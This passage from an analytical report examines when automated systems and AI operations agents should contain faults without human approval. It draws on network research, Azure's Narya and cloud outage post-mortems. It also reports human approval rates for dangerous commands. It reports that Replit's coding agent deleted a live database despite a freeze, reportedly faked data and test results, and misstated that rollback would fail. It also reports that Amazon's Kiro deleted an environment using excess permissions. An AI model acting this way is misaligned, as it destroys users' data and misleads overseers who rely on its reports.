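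5. When a repaired link returns to service, a slower program looks at all the corrupting links that are still on and works out which of them to switch off.

The check on a new link takes at most 0.3 seconds on the largest network. The last step is harder because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. But about 99% of racks would stay above their limits even if every corrupting link were off, so the program ignores those racks and finds the best combination for the rest in under a minute.

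Zhuo and colleagues simulated CorrOpt on three months of records from two networks. When each rack had to keep 75% of its paths, CorrOpt reduced corruption losses to between a thousandth and a millionth of those under the older check. The average share of available paths fell by at most 0.2%. When racks had to keep only 25%, the two methods did equally well, since both could switch off nearly every corrupting link.

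These results come from a simulation, and the provider had not deployed the new check. The simulation counted only corrupted packets, so it would have missed any slowdown on the remaining links. Under realistic limits, up to 15% of corrupting links had to stay on, because switching them off would have left some racks with too few paths.

### How repairs limit holding

The provider did deploy the part of CorrOpt that recommends repairs. Technicians had been following much the same steps whatever the cause, and their first repair attempt succeeded half the time. CorrOpt instead bases its recommendation on a comparison of the light levels at the two ends of a link. For example, weak light in one direction suggests a dirty connector, while weak light in both suggests a damaged cable.

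Over about ten weeks, CorrOpt issued nearly 2,000 recommendations, and 58% of first repairs succeeded. A repair counted as successful if the link needed no new ticket within a week. Zhuo and colleagues read 322 of the tickets and found that technicians had ignored the advice 30% of the time. When they followed it, 80% of repairs succeeded. The paper's claimed 60% improvement is the rise from the earlier success rate of 50% to this 80%, but across all repairs the rate rose only to 58%, a 16% improvement.

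The figures are also hard to reconcile. If technicians followed the advice in 70% of cases and succeeded in 80% of those, these cases alone account for 56 points of the 58% overall success rate. Technicians who ignored the advice would then have succeeded only about 7% of the time, far less often than before CorrOpt, so the tickets that Zhuo and colleagues read probably weren't typical.

More accurate repairs allow more holding. If a failed first attempt adds two days and the second always works, a link is out of service for an average of 3 days at 50% accuracy and 2.4 days at 80%. In a simulation with the 75% limit, the higher accuracy reduced corruption losses by 30%, because links returned to service sooner and others could then be switched off.

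Repairs also caused damage. Technicians sometimes tripped over cables, replaced the wrong part or cut the power by accident. When one link failed in a cable that carried four, replacing the cable took the three healthy links out of service. This supports the split policy's assumption that repairs are riskier than holds, at least when people do the repairs by hand.

Zhuo and colleagues also came to think that switching a link off was the wrong way to hold it, because doing so stopped the optical measurements that technicians needed for diagnosis. Moving traffic off the link but leaving it on would preserve those measurements and let technicians test a repair before customers used the link again.

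### Holding by trial and error

Five years earlier, Wu, Turner and colleagues had proposed *NetPilot*, software that could hold a wider range of network faults without knowing their causes. NetPilot lists the components that might be at fault, predicts what would happen if it switched off or restarted each one, and discards any action that looks unsafe. It then tries the rest in order. If an action doesn't help, NetPilot reverses it and tries the next.

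The prediction covers how many servers would stay connected, how many packets the network would lose and how busy the busiest link would be. On a small test network, its error for the busiest link was at most 5% of that link's capacity, while the engineers' usual method was sometimes off by more than 20%. Engineers working by hand considered only the links next to the component and missed overloads further away.

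Wu and colleagues also examined six months of serious failures in several data centres. Switching off or restarting a component could have contained 62% of them. The others were configuration errors, most of which affected several switches at once, so no single component was worth isolating. An agent that could only hold a failing system would have been little use for these.

In one real incident, two bad links caused high error rates on 28 ports because switches passed damaged packets along before checking them. Engineers needed three and a half hours and ten wrong guesses to find both links. When Wu and colleagues replayed the records, NetPilot identified them in under 15 minutes. In another test, it restarted two healthy switches before reaching the faulty one, but still finished in about 20 minutes. The two mistaken holds did little harm because NetPilot had already checked that the network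 could spare each switch.

NetPilot's tests used replays, simulations and the small test network, so they don't show how it would have performed on live traffic.

### Testing holds on real customers

Microsoft's Narya acted on live systems in Azure, the company's cloud service. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) reports on its first 15 months there. Narya predicted which machines would soon fail and chose a response for each. It could stop placing new customer programs on the machine, move existing ones elsewhere while they ran, restart the machine, send it for repair or do nothing.

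Narya assigned machines to responses at random to find out which response worked best. It counted interruptions to customers over the following weeks, including those on the machines that received the moved programs. A later version gradually shifted towards whichever response was working best. In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the faults it covered by an estimated 26% compared with Azure's earlier fixed plan. Choosing the best response every time would have reduced them by 35%.

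Some results surprised the engineers:

- For one storage error, the old plan blocked new work for a week, forced any remaining programs off the machine and sent it for diagnosis. Narya tested lifting the block after a week instead. Once Microsoft adopted this, it prevented half of the interruptions linked to the error, some of whose causes clear up without a repair.
- A restart that preserves customers' programs had looked promising in offline tests. Narya tried it on 51 machines with disk-controller errors, and it failed on all of them because the machines didn't meet the conditions for starting it.
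- For another disk problem, doing nothing looked slightly better than moving programs away until late March 2020, when moving them became consistently better. The engineers never found out why.

The first result complicates the earlier advice to page an engineer when a hold expires, because letting the hold expire can be better than sending every machine for repair when the fault often clears by itself. But Microsoft learned this by comparing outcomes across many machines, and a company that guessed instead could put a faulty machine back into use.

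About 79% of Narya's predictions were correct, so roughly one in five was a false alarm. This is the closest figure in these studies to a measured rate of false holds on live systems, although some of the flagged machines were in a group on which Narya took no action. Moving a running program usually causes only a brief pause, so Microsoft could tolerate many false alarms. Narya also missed about half of the failures it was meant to predict.

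Several safeguards limited the damage from mistakes. Narya could block only a limited number of machines in a cluster at once, and rate limits prevented a burst of actions from causing a wider failure. Another program monitored for prediction rules that suddenly flagged too many machines, and caught one that began flagging healthy machines after a firmware update in mid-2020. People still reviewed the results, partly because some harm to customers showed up only in support requests.

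Microsoft has since built a successor that also repairs machines. According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, the new system began operating in 2024 and further reduced reboots by more than 36%.

### When doing nothing is best

CorrOpt and NetPilot both try to keep enough capacity in the network, but neither measures how fast customers' connections run. SWARM, a more recent system from Microsoft researchers and others, ranks possible responses by their predicted effect on those connections. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the SWARM paper. An earlier version, *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023), works through a simplified pair of real faults.

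When a link starts losing about one packet in 100,000, the cloud provider's rule is to switch it off if at least half of the switch's uplinks still work. In a simulation, the slowest 1% of connections got at most 3.6 megabits a second with the link off, compared with 14.2 with it on, because the packet loss did less harm than the congestion from switching the link off. Switching off a link that loses one packet in a hundred may well be right.

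Then somebody cuts another cable while the first link is still off.

| Response to the cut cable | Speed below which the slowest 1% of connections fall |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.7 Mbps |
| Switch off the congested link or switch, as NetPilot would | 3.17 Mbps |
| Shift some traffic away from congested links | 3.2 Mbps |
| Switch the first faulty link back on | 14.2 Mbps |

The best response is to lift the earlier hold, even though nobody has repaired the link. The split policy does not specify who may lift a hold, and if a human had to approve it, customers would have slow connections until then. A company could let the agent lift its own holds whenever keeping them is predicted to do more harm than the fault, though few faults are as predictable as a link with a known, tiny error rate.

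In common failures, SWARM chose either the best response or one at most 9% worse. In more complicated failures, its choice was up to 29% worse than the best. The usual measure of a false hold also looks too narrow, because switching off the first link left customers worse off even though the link was faulty and switching it off stopped the corruption.

### Agents that hold and repair a network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that handle incidents in a major cloud provider's network. One classifies the incident, another plans a response, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The agents make repairs as well as holds, so the system doesn't follow the policy of requiring human approval for repairs.

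Before making a change, the system works out which customers the change could affect, whether other equipment can take over and whether changes already under way would add to the risk. If the possible impact is too large, it blocks the change and calls an engineer. It also limits how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. Fixed software rules check every plan a language model writes, and critical decisions require the same result from several separate model runs.

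The system saves a device's configuration before changing it, and restores it if the device's health gets worse. As at Google, agents have more autonomy for some kinds of incident than for others, and they automatically lose that autonomy for any kind where they fail too often.

Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. They acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions visibly affected customers. If these figures are accurate, they seriously challenge the split policy, because they suggest that agents can safely make many repairs without approval.

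But Malik works on Azure's networking team, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, the exact length of the trial or the list of well-understood causes. Without the number of actions, zero harm to customers could mean a very safe system or a short trial. The comparison with human engineers may be unfair if the agents handled the easiest incidents. The low rate of unnecessary action may come partly from the agents passing doubtful cases to engineers, as seems to have happened in Dai and colleagues' tests.

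### Isolation in computer security

Security teams divide the work in a similar way. Products that protect laptops and servers can automatically cut an apparently infected machine off from the network, usually leaving a connection for the security team. Some can also suspend a user's account. Waiting for approval could give the attacker time to spread to other machines. Analysts then find out how the attacker got in, clean the machine and decide when it can return to use.

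A large share of isolations can be mistakes even when detection is accurate, because few machines are infected at any one time. Suppose five of a hypothetical company's 10,000 laptops are infected. Its security product isolates all five, but also isolates 0.1% of the healthy laptops, which is about ten. Ten of the 15 isolations, or 67%, are then mistakes. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.1%, but the 67% is the figure comparable to Narya's one in five, because both measure the share of alarms that were false.

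Whether that is acceptable depends on the machine. Cutting off a salesperson's laptop for an hour is annoying, but doing the same to the shop's payment server causes an outage. Attackers can also exploit automatic isolation by making a healthy server look infected. Faults such as dirty fibre involve no such deception, so a false-alarm rate from a data-centre network may underestimate the rate in security work.

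### What a general agent could copy

The older systems show that software can safely hold some faults without approval, but they don't show that a language-model agent can. Bilal and colleagues' survey likewise separates direct tests of language-model agents from evidence about older kinds of automation. The older evidence is most useful where an agent works under conditions similar to those of the older systems.

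The easiest of these to copy is a narrow set of actions. The link software had one action and Narya had a short list. An agent that can run almost any command has far more ways to do damage, and nobody can test them all. Google's Actus already restricts its agent to a list of tools. Narya's experiments are harder to copy. They took a median of about 30 days to identify the best response, even with hundreds or thousands of requests a day, so a company that makes six holds a day would need years to learn as much.

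A limit on lost capacity suits drains particularly well because software can calculate the load on the remaining cells, as in the earlier arithmetic. A limit is also possible for the shop's other holding moves, but it accounts for less of the harm.

| Holding move | A limit that software could check | What the limit could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | Load on the remaining cells at the daily peak | A fault that follows the traffic to another cell |
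| Shed | Share of requests refused | Customers who never come back |
| Freeze | Number of changes waiting | An urgent security patch among them |
| Pin | Days since the pin began | A flaw discovered on the first day |

CorrOpt's example with 25 paths also suggests that the limit should apply to the whole route an order takes through the shop, from the website to the payment database. If each service has an agent with its own allowance, every agent can stay within its allowance while customers lose most of the capacity they need.

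The repair queue may be the hardest condition to copy. Each link the software switched off got its own ticket, and the provider employed technicians to work through them. In a software company, the engineers who could repair a fault usually have other work, and a hold that stops the harm makes the repair look less urgent. Naming an owner for every hold helps only if that person has time to make the repair.

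The provider's software also kept checking links after technicians returned them to service. If a link corrupted packets again, the software switched it off and opened another ticket. Zhuo and colleagues show one link that went through this three times before a technician replaced the fibre. An operations agent could likewise watch for the original fault after every repair, instead of closing the incident as soon as the alert clears.

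## Incident reports: damage done by holding moves and by unapproved repairs

Records from systems such as Narya show how holds usually turn out, but they show much less about how a hold occasionally causes a larger failure than the fault it was meant to contain. The best public evidence on such failures comes from post-incident reports, in which companies explain serious outages to their customers. In the best-documented cases, people or ordinary automation made the holds that went wrong. AI agents appear mostly in reports of deletions that nobody had properly approved.

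### YouTube: shedding that spread the failure

In 2016 a bug in YouTube's caching system, which keeps frequently used data in memory, stopped people around the world from watching videos. Google tried to relieve the servers by shedding load, but this set off a cascading failure instead of fixing the outage. The whole outage lasted fifteen minutes.

*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, doesn't explain how the shedding spread the failure or what ended it. A retry storm is one possible cause of the spread. Engineers probably started the shedding, since Walcer and colleagues warn against trying such a process for the first time during an outage.

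Google's main lesson was that the risk of a mitigation should match the severity of the outage. Walcer and colleagues compare using too risky a mitigation to moving house because of a spider. The lesson is consistent with the threshold for holding first, under which a more harmful fault justifies a riskier hold.

Google also concluded from a different incident that companies should automate their mitigations. In March 2023, several network devices failed at almost the same time, causing an outage that lasted six days and affected an estimated 70% of services to some degree. Walcer and colleagues argue that when a clear signal shows a particular failure is happening, software should start the mitigation and engineers can look for the cause later. This supports holding without approval, but only for failures the company already knows how to recognise. A general agent would also hold the system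 in situations nobody had foreseen.

In *You can't judge risk in hindsight*, a post on his software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein objects to the lesson about severity. He asks how Google knows that the shedding was risky. Any action looks reckless after a bad outcome, but responders can judge it only by what they understood at the time. He quotes the safety researcher Richard Cook, who wrote that all practitioners' actions are gambles, including the ones that turn out well.

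The objection is fair to the engineers, but a company knows in advance whether anyone has tested its shedding process. It could let an agent make only the holds that engineers have rehearsed. Google has done more such testing since the YouTube outage. But a control that has worked many times can still fail when somebody uses it in a slightly new way.

### Cloudflare: a killswitch that reached every server

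Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. In early December 2025 its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. To inspect larger requests, they raised the amount of each request that Cloudflare's servers keep in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released the change gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size.

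The tool did nothing for customers, so on 5 December the engineers turned it off with a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. According to Cloudflare (2025), they had used the killswitch in earlier incidents, and they followed the standard procedure for it.

Each rule in Cloudflare's system selects some traffic and applies an action to it, such as blocking it. The testing tool used an action called "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Nobody had applied the killswitch to such a rule before. The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but the rule's action was still listed as "execute", so later code tried to store the results in an object that exists only if the rule has run. This bug, which had been in the code for years, made the program fail, and visitors got an error instead of the website.

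The React change was going out in stages, but the killswitch used a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Engineers applied the killswitch at 08:47, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers reversed the killswitch change at 09:11. Service returned to normal a minute later. The affected customers, who used an older version of Cloudflare's software with a standard set of rules, accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

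This was not a typical hold, because the testing tool wasn't harming anyone, but it shows that a control built for emergencies can cause one. Faster reversal would have helped, but another approver probably would not have, since the action looked harmless and followed the procedure. Undoing the change took only about a minute, but engineers didn't begin until 21 minutes after Cloudflare declared the incident. An agent that checked the error rate after every action, as STRATUS does, might have reversed the change by 08:50 if it had permission to lift its own hold.

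Releasing the killswitch in stages would also have limited the damage. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that the outage is one of many caused by changes that companies released everywhere at once. A 2023 outage of this kind cost the monitoring company Datadog $5 million. But killswitches are meant to work quickly, and a slow one may be useless against a fast-spreading fault. As a compromise, a company could first apply each hold to 1% of its servers for half a minute. At Cloudflare, that would have exposed the bug while affecting about 0.3% of traffic.

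Cloudflare had already promised similar protections after a longer outage on 18 November, but hadn't finished building them. After the December outage it froze all changes to its network until it had better ways to undo them. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein still favours killswitches, because they give responders more options when a system behaves unexpectedly. But every such feature also makes the system more complicated and adds new ways for it to fail.

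### Amazon Web Services: health checks that removed healthy servers

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automation erased the internet address of DynamoDB in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services rely on this database. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption left a backlog in the software that starts and connects new servers. Hours later, a safety system turned this backlog into a second outage.

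The safety system belonged to Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads customers' traffic across servers. It regularly checks the health of each component and removes any that fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

1. The health-check system put new servers into use before their network connections were fully working.
2. Some checks therefore failed even though the servers and load balancers were healthy. The system removed these components, then returned them when the next check succeeded.
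3. This constant switching put more load on the health-check system and delayed its checks.
4. The delays triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more working capacity out of service.
5. Where the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic, customers got connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended these errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the backlog had cleared. For about four and a half hours, customers would have had no automatic failover if a zone had really failed. The engineers accepted that risk because the failover was responding to false readings and doing harm.

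Ordinary automation made the harmful hold, and engineers stopped it by pinning the failover setting, which was also a hold. An agent that relied on the same health checks could have made the same mistake, because an incident can corrupt the evidence the agent uses to decide what to drain. The agent might have noticed that the supposedly unhealthy servers kept recovering, but the split policy would not have required it to check.

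Requiring approval for every removal would be impractical because health checks run continuously across a huge number of servers. AWS instead plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. This is another reason to cap lost capacity in any policy that lets agents drain servers without approval.

The same report also describes holds that worked. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work to the overloaded software that manages AWS's physical servers, and restarted parts of it. By 5:28 the software had regained control of all the servers. But the limits also caused AWS to refuse many customers' requests for new servers, and engineers didn't begin relaxing them until 11:23, almost six hours after the software had regained control.

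### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft had a similar failure a year later, on 12 November 2026, when its email service and many related products became unreachable for many customers. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* puts the impact at just under 24 hours. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a dormant Windows defect made gateway servers stop responding under increased load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. The servers could normally have handled all three at once. A Microsoft executive said the defect caused "lock contention", in which parts of a program get stuck waiting for access to the same resource (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*).

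When servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed traffic. This holding move, similar to a drain, is ordinarily sensible, but here the extra load triggered the defect. Greenbaum (2026), in *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage*, describes failures cascading across groups of servers. Microsoft insists that AI did not cause the outage, according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*.

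Banks and airlines also had outages that week, and many people online blamed AI agents. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collects the companies' explanations. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, and the US aviation regulator said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. None of these explanations mentions an AI agent holding a system.

Some of the damage may have come from repairs that people approved. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank outages and an outage at the National Security Agency to badly applied security patches. Companies were rushing to close flaws that AI models had found. One software executive told Forlini that the person approving such a patch sees only a recommendation, not the systems the patch affects.

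The number of outages was also less unusual than it seemed. There were three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five, even though Americans sent nearly 6 million problem reports to the website Downdetector in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. Random events often cluster. If twelve plane crashes happened at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one each month would be about 1 in 19,000, as Hochstein explains in the post about Cloudflare.

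There seem to be no published reports from late 2026 of an operations agent causing harm with a holding move. This is only mildly reassuring, because many agents still need approval before they act, and companies have little reason to publish small mistakes or to mention that an agent made them.

### Waymo: stopped cars and a queue for confirmation

The closest case of an AI system's own hold causing harm involves Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut electricity to as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of the taxis stopped in the middle of the street.

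Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so they can usually cross without help. Sometimes a car sends a request for a human to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

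Such a queue grows like a backlog of open holds, but within minutes. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive (invented figures), 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

Stopping is a cautious choice for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block other traffic, including fire engines. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so remote staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

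Operations agents could create a similar queue. In a regional outage, agents on different services might all hold their systems and request repairs within minutes of one another. Each hold would then stay in place until a human reached its request. This is more a problem with the approval gate than with unapproved holds, and requiring approval for holds too would make the queue longer.

The comparison is limited because a freeze or a drain can reduce the harm from a fault, while stopping a taxi does nothing to restore the power. Waymo's staff were also confirming a routine manoeuvre, which should take much less time than reviewing a repair. The queue may not explain every stopped car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't receive an answer.

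Waymo responded by reducing the need for confirmation. It had introduced the confirmation checks when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars more information about power failures so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. A company with an approval gate should test it with the number of requests it would receive on its worst day.

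### Replit and Kiro: deletions without adequate approval

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). AI Incident Database's *Replit* adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and invented test results.

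The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after database queries returned nothing. That suggests it may have been trying to correct an apparent fault, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, especially when it has just been wrong about the rollback.

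The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then turned to better safeguards than a stricter instruction. It began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

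The second case, at Amazon, is disputed. In mid-December 2025 a tool that shows AWS customers their cloud spending stopped working in one region. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire's summary of the report, the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee in the same report as saying the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

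Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed user error. It said someone had misconfigured the access permissions, and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

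The two accounts disagree mainly about blame. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and both accounts suggest that an agent had more power than intended. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon said this incident did not happen at AWS, and a spokesperson later said it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

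Having a human act on an AI tool's advice doesn't always prevent an outage. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon said AI tools were involved in only one of the outages it reviewed. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages, and said its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread too widely.

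The split policy would have treated an AI agent's part in these cases as follows.

| Case | Who or what acted | If an operations agent had done the same |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, shedding | Probably engineers | No approval needed |
| Cloudflare, killswitch | Engineers | Unclear, since switching off a feature can be a hold or a repair |
| AWS, failover | Ordinary automation | No approval needed |
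| Microsoft, redistributing traffic | Ordinary automation | No approval needed |
| Replit, deleting a database | AI coding agent | Approval needed |
| Kiro, deleting an environment | AI coding agent, according to the Financial Times | Approval needed |

Requiring approval for repairs is useful in the two deletion cases, but only if software enforces it. The policy does not protect against the harmful holds. Requiring approval for holds might not have prevented them either, since people probably chose the shedding at YouTube and certainly chose the killswitch at Cloudflare. Capacity limits, staged release and quick reversal would have been more useful.

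### Do most major failures involve a safety measure?

In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Surfing Complexity), Hochstein proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual attempt to deal with a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a part whose main purpose is to improve reliability. If he is right, holds and the software that makes them deserve at least as much suspicion as repairs.

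A plausible explanation for the conjecture is that engineers at a mature company have already guarded against simple faults, such as the failure of one machine, so the remaining failures get past those guards or start in them. Hochstein gives three examples from AWS. In 2012 a program that monitored storage servers leaked memory. In 2015 healthy database servers took themselves out of service. In 2017 an engineer investigating a slow billing system set off an outage of AWS's main storage service.

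The more recent cases fit to varying degrees. Google's shedding was an attempt to mitigate, but the original problem was not minor, since YouTube was already down worldwide. Cloudflare's killswitch, AWS's health checks and the automation that erased DynamoDB's address all existed to improve reliability. Microsoft's outage fits less well, because it began with an ordinary defect and the redistribution of traffic came afterwards.

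These cases don't confirm the conjecture, because they were selected for involving holds. Involvement is also weak evidence of harm, since large systems contain so many health checks, failovers and limits that almost any major outage will involve one, whether or not it made things worse. In a fairer test, independent reviewers would examine every major outage at several companies over a fixed period and judge whether each would have been smaller without the safety measure. They would also review a sample of minor incidents, because safety measures may be just as common there.

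Even if the conjecture were confirmed, it wouldn't show that holds are dangerous. It concerns the share of major outages that involve a safety measure, which could be high even if holds rarely cause major outages. A company deciding whether to let an agent hold needs to know what share of holds cause a major outage.

### The missing denominator

The risk of a hold is the share of holds that cause serious damage. Incident reports help count the damaging holds but almost never give the total. Cloudflare says only that it had used its killswitch "on a number of occasions". One outage in five uses would be alarming, while one in 5,000 would be a good record, though the engineers had still never tried the killswitch on the type of rule involved in the outage.

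Suppose two companies each had four major outages caused by drains in the past five years. The first made 400 drains and the second made 40,000. Their public reports might look the same, but the risk per drain is 1% at the first company and 0.01% at the second. With a three-minute wait for approval and the costs from the online shop example, the first company's agent should always ask under the threshold rule, while the second company's agent should often drain at once.

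Successful holds rarely get a report because nothing dramatic follows. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Walker, "No one notices when things go right." Gergely makes the same point about releasing changes in stages, which takes a lot of work and has no visible result when it succeeds. AWS commits to a public summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact or results from a major power or network failure, so a drain that prevents such an event would not lead to a summary.

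Some of the missing cases count against holding. A needless drain that slows a website for an hour usually won't get a public report, and neither will a forgotten pin that delays a security update if no attack follows. So public reports probably make disastrous holds look more common than they are, while leaving out most of the everyday harm that holds do. They also make delay look less harmful than it is, because when a fault spreads after nobody held the system in time, the report will usually list the fault as the cause.

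Incident reports are more useful as a source of tests. Before letting an agent drain servers without approval, a company could recreate the AWS failure in a test system by making health checks fail on healthy machines, then see whether the agent keeps removing them. It could recreate the Cloudflare failure by making a trusted killswitch produce errors, then measure how long the agent takes to reverse its own action.

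## Human approvers: what studies show and what being in charge requires

Capacity limits and quick reversal can contain a bad hold, but the split policy relies on a human to stop a bad repair. Suppose the online shop's agent freezes the release at 14:12 and drains the first zone a minute later. At 14:20 it asks the on-call engineer to approve a change to a faulty payment setting. By then the agent has chosen the system's current state, selected the evidence, and written the diagnosis and the repair. The engineer has known about the incident for ten minutes. Refusing the repair won't return the shop to normal, because the release will still be frozen and the zone drained.

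### How a hold changes the decision

A hold can make careful review worth its cost. With the earlier figures for the fault and the drain, ten minutes of review costs the shop $6,000 with the drain in place and $20,000 without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one proposed repair in fifty would cause a $500,000 failure, and that ten minutes of careful review would catch it. The review would prevent an average of $10,000 in losses, which is more than it costs only if the agent has already drained the zone. This seems a better argument for the split policy than the claim that holds are easy to undo.

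The same hold can also push the engineer towards approval. Suppose the evening peak starts at 18:00 and the two remaining zones can't handle it. An engineer who gets the request at 14:20 has hours to think, but one who gets it at 17:50 has only ten minutes, and refusing means either turning customers away or sending them back to the faulty zone. This pressure can sway the engineer even if the agent didn't intend it.

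Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from a monitoring software vendor, recommends that every approval request explain what happens if the engineer declines or does nothing. In Elastic's example, a stale price cache in a checkout service, declining means that no action runs. Under the split policy, declining leaves a hold in place, and the hold does more harm the longer it lasts. Elastic also warns companies not to treat silence as approval. That is good advice, but silence during a hold still has an effect, because the zone stays drained until somebody answers.

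The shop could reduce the pressure by showing the engineer what losses the hold has caused so far and when it will become unsafe. The request could also offer more than two choices, because an engineer who distrusts the repair might want to lift the drain, replace it with a less disruptive hold, or keep it for another hour while a colleague checks the evidence.

### When automation fails

Psychologists have studied for decades how well people take over from machines. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments in which people did tasks such as monitoring an industrial process or managing air traffic with varying amounts of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance. A value of 1 means performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 means it always got worse.

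The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The loss was most consistent when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the averages were 0.68 while it worked and −0.90 when it broke down, although the −0.90 seems to come from only two of them.

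Google's AI Alert only gathers evidence, which is safer than choosing actions. An agent under the split policy chooses both the hold and then the repair. The researchers think that choosing actions helps people stay aware of what a system is doing, so a company could ask engineers to write down the repair they would make before showing them the agent's. This would take a few minutes, and a good hold gives them that time.

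The evidence has limits. Most participants were students, and the correlations measure how consistently performance fell but not by how much. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. The breakdowns were also obvious because the automation stopped working, whereas a wrong repair from an agent that still seems to be working may be harder to notice.

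### How often people approve what they should refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people approve dangerous commands. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running most commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

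Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own systems, and nothing they cared about was at risk. An engineer whose shop is losing money has more reason to read what they're approving. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. Even so, engineers could do several times better than 13.6% and still miss most dangerous repairs.

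Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most requests are probably safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Proposed repairs are more like these plans than routine permission requests, because they are less frequent and have larger consequences, so engineers would probably refuse more than 3% of them. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan.

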